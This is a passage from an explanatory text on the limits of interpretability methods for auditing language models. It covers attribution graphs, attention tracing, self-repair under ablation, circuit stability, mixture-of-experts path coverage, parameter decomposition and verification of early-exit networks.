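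### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows how features in a network contribute to later features and to the output on one prompt. Researchers used such graphs to find the Texas features in the experiment above. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
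2. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention weights, along with the errors that the substitute makes.
3. They build a version of the model for this prompt alone, which reuses the recorded attention weights and adds the errors back. Its output matches the original exactly.
4. They connect each feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ with an edge of size $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the linear connection.

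Because the attention weights are now constants, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph therefore explains the output given where the model attended, but not why it attended there.

This can make its predictions badly wrong. Suppose the word with a weight of 0.05 in the attention head described earlier carries the Japan feature. If an auditor deletes the France feature, a graph with frozen attention predicts that Japan's contribution will stay at 0.05. In the real head, "Tower" loses most of its weight, and the weight on the Japan word rises to 0.58.

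Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the name "National Digital Analytics Group" and an opening bracket followed by N, and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that this word matters mainly through its effect on attention.

The substitute is also imperfect. The largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding those that were easiest for the original. The researchers therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model, and the results generally agree with the graphs in broad terms.

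A cross-layer transcoder's features can write to every later layer, so the transcoder can skip steps that the network performs. In a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two layers, a trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output using first-layer features alone. It left out the step in which the second layer reads the first layer's results. An audit based on this transcoder would miss that dependence between layers, which is the kind that midway routing relies on.

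### Explaining where a model attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention itself. Because queries and keys are linear functions of the hidden states, an attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s \sum_t a_s\, b_t\, \big(u_s^\top W_{QK}\, v_t\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

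Here, $a_s$ and $u_s$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, $b_t$ and $v_t$ are those of a feature at the position it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The older kind of graph shows only that the model took "Sally" from the earlier mention. The new terms show that the heads involved attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. To test this attention route by intervention, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for such names from the heads' keys without changing what the heads could copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

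Sometimes the choice of heads is most of the computation. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set when it doesn't, although they had expected the model to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

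The method explains a score but not the competition between positions, and a head may attend to one word mainly because all the others scored low. Long chains of heads are also a problem because, with 12 heads per layer, there are $12^5$, or about 249,000, ways to pass through one head in each of five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by extracting features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But edges through the MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

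*DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] but treats attention weights as constants, and calls explaining them a separate, harder problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the features that queries and keys match on, without first training a tool to extract them.

Another option is to simplify the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains a model to use sparser attention. In the retrained model, on a prompt about the opposite of "large", five key–query pairs accounted for 80% of the attribution that ran from the "large" features to the answer "small". The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit. However, the simpler circuit describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

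### When other parts take over

Removing a mechanism is the usual way to find out what it does, but the removal can change what later mechanisms do. Suppose head A writes $a = 1$ into the hidden state, a later head B writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9 - a)$, and the answer depends on the sum of the two outputs.

| Heads removed | A writes | B writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
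| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the sum by only 0.1, even though A produced the whole result in the original run, an effect researchers call self-repair. Removing B changes nothing, so someone testing one head at a time might conclude that neither matters much.

In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to change the answer. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer starts attending to it. Consistent with this, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

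Removing a part while the rest of the network is frozen measures what that part contributed to the original run. If the rest can respond, the test measures how a working model would behave without the part. Both results are valid, but an auditor who reports only the frozen test could expect a deletion to stop a behaviour that another mechanism will restore. Reporting only the other test could lead the auditor to declare an important mechanism harmless.

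### Circuits found on different inputs

An audit also depends on the examples used to find the circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. With one discovery method, parts that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

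The circuits made of large parts were stable but not specific to a task. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A single MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so an auditor who knows only the layer learns little about which computation takes place there. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but an auditor who listed the common neurons would miss most of the circuit on a typical example.

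A difference between two circuits can also come from the discovery method rather than the model. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits), two methods applied to the same task found circuits with an overlap of 0.23. One of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different circuits perform different computations. The models had to repeat a token that had followed the same words earlier in the text. For example, after A B C D and later A B C, the correct continuation is D. Four conditions used tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to frequent, and a fifth was mixed. An automatic search for circuits, run three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, produced 75 circuits.

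The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and internal results from one band could replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also found different circuits, so the search itself caused much of the variation.

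A test that never finds real differences would give the same result. To rule this out, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. By directly removing parts of the models, they confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules. The search and comparisons then detected this difference. The main experiment could still have missed very small effects, or differences in which positions and features the model used.

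Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits overestimates how well they work. It keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, even those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, because the extra connections let information travel along routes outside the circuit.

An auditor who finds a new circuit on new inputs therefore has reason to investigate, but does not yet have proof of a new mechanism. The auditor can check by running each circuit on the inputs where the other was found. But the copying task probably needs much the same computation for every token, so it cannot show how often circuits really differ between, say, questions about landmarks and questions about films.

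### How many paths there are to check

In a mixture of experts, the number of possible routes is easy to calculate. If we record only the highest-scoring of the 128 experts at each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the number of paths is

$$128^{48} = 2^{336} \approx 10^{101}.$$

Recording all eight active experts raises the number of possible paths to about $10^{583}$. Nobody can test them all, but real text reaches only a tiny fraction. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day for a century would follow at most about $3.7 \times 10^{16}$ paths, because each token follows one.

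A more practical measure is how much future traffic will follow paths that the auditor has already seen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the share that will not:

$$\text{share on unseen paths} \approx \frac{\text{number of paths seen exactly once}}{\text{number of tokens sampled}}.$$

Suppose an auditor samples a million tokens and finds 20,000 paths that occur only once. The estimated chance that a new token from the same source takes an unseen path is then 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%. This works because a new token should be about as likely to take an unseen path as a token picked at random from the sample is to have a path that no other token in the sample took.

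At a billion tokens a day, 2% is 20 million tokens. The estimate holds only if future traffic resembles the sample. Users who write in another language, or who search for unusual behaviour, may trigger unseen paths far more often. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the sample should include many documents.

The percentage depends on how much detail the auditor includes in a path. If a path covers only two layers, there are 16,384 possibilities, and a large sample might contain nearly all the ones in regular use. If it covers 48 layers, most sampled paths might be new. A report of 98% coverage therefore means little unless it specifies the number of layers and whether it counts one expert per layer or all eight.

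Seeing a path is also not enough to check it, because two tokens on the same path can carry different content, attend to different words and activate different neurons within each expert. If the auditor tests a million independent tokens and finds no fault, the fault rate in similar traffic is below about three per million with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 3,000 faults per billion tokens.

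Coverage becomes more manageable if faults come from pairs of experts instead of whole paths. There are 1,128 pairs of layers and $128^2$ pairs of experts for each, or about 18.5 million combinations. Each path tests 1,128 of them, and a well-designed set of 16,384 paths would cover them all. For combinations of three experts, the total rises to about 36 billion, and faults may involve even more experts. The auditor would also have to find inputs that produce the chosen paths, or override the router and risk testing states that never arise in use.

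### Expert paths and changes to the router

The expert paths that Ye and colleagues propose as the unit of interpretation would suit an audit, because a path is a short, exact record of the route. Their finding that tokens on the same path often have related meanings supports using paths to sort tokens, but is weaker evidence that a path explains what the model does. An automatic check rated at least 95% of sampled token groups interpretable, whether Ye and colleagues formed them from the part of the hidden state that the router reads, the part it ignores or the whole state. So passing that check doesn't show that the tokens in a group share a mechanism. Their ten million tokens could also cover at most ten million of the 35 trillion possible nine-layer paths.

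Changing the route would provide stronger evidence. Because a router makes a discrete choice, an experimenter can record the choices from one run and impose them on another. This separates an expert's own contribution from the response of later routers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.80 in the ordinary run. If the experimenter removes one expert and imposes the recorded choices on all later layers, the probability falls to 0.30. If the experimenter removes the same expert but lets the later routers choose again, it falls only to 0.65. The expert contributed 0.50 to the original run, and rerouting recovered 0.35 of that.

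The tools for such an experiment exist, since DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing already trains a model on saved routing choices. But the results so far do not answer the question. Yoon and colleagues replaced the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B's last expert layer, where no later router could respond. Ye and colleagues have only proposed such interventions.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

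$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. The remainder, $\Delta$, should be small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. A piece of an attention layer can also span several heads.

For each token, a second network gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a factor between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Some of the factors are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

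The output must stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces is removed, because removing them all together can hide their effects. If one piece adds 1 to a result and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the result unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Under the stricter test of trying every combination, both pieces count as important.

It also rules out a decomposition that would make an audit worthless. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every training example, each giving the right output for that example alone. Every individual explanation would be perfect, but together they would form a lookup table that reveals nothing about the original model. Under the stricter test, the weights invented for one example must not disturb any other. If the pieces in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$, then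 using both sets should work for both inputs:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2).$$

An auditor could then combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, even if different inputs take different routes. The lookup-table argument depends on something close to this.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. Many had a recognisable role, and the researchers edited one piece to change the model's predictions of emoticons as intended. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would have about 150 million pieces, far below a quadrillion.

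The condition for combining explanations only partly holds. The table shows how much the adversary could change the model's predictions by shrinking pieces that were supposed to be unimportant. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Steps the adversary takes | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
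| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With enough search, the adversary can wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but argue that complete robustness may be too much to ask, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from many circuits that play no real part. How much robustness an audit needs is an open question. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that adversarial tests seemed important for finding the right pieces, which casts some doubt on circuits found without such tests.

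Keeping only the important pieces also raises the loss on new text, from 2.71 for the original model to between 2.94 and 3.02 for the reduced versions. The original had reached about that loss after 8–12% of its training. Some of what the model learned must therefore depend on pieces that the method leaves out.

The decomposition can identify a route only after the model has run, because the network that assigns importance reads the hidden activations of every layer. The researchers then trace connections between pieces using gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes and can underestimate the effect of removing something. In the Eiffel Tower example, the gradient estimate is that lowering the score of "Tower" from 4 to 0 would reduce its attention weight by 0.24, but the actual reduction is 0.72.

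Training a model to have mostly zero weights might make its parts easier to interpret from the start. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimer, 2026) found that only 12–31% of the weights in such a model had a single short description of their use.

### Proofs for networks with early exits

Formal verification uses a proof to cover every input in a given range instead of testing samples. *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks with early exits. In these networks, a small change to the input can change both the answer and the number of layers that run, so a proof has to cover each exit that the inputs might reach.

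Suppose a network has one input number $x$ and two exits. It stops at the first exit if $3x - 5 \geq 1$, which means $x \geq 2$. The first exit answers "cat" if $2x - 3$ is positive, and the second answers "cat" if $4 - x$ is positive. To prove that the answer is "cat" for every $x$ from 1.8 to 2.2, we can split the range:

- If $x$ is between 2 and 2.2, the network uses the first exit, and $2x - 3$ is at least 1.
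- If $x$ is at least 1.8 but less than 2, it uses the second exit, and $4 - x$ is greater than 2.

The inputs take two routes, but all get the same answer. In a real network, each case also contains many ReLU gates that may be open or shut, and a solver has to account for those too.

Such a proof guarantees an output only for the range it covers, and it doesn't identify the mechanism behind that output. It suits early exits because the number of possible routes grows slowly with depth. A network with an exit after each of its 24 layers has 24 routes. If the network could skip any combination of those layers, a proof would have to cover or exclude about 16.8 million routes.
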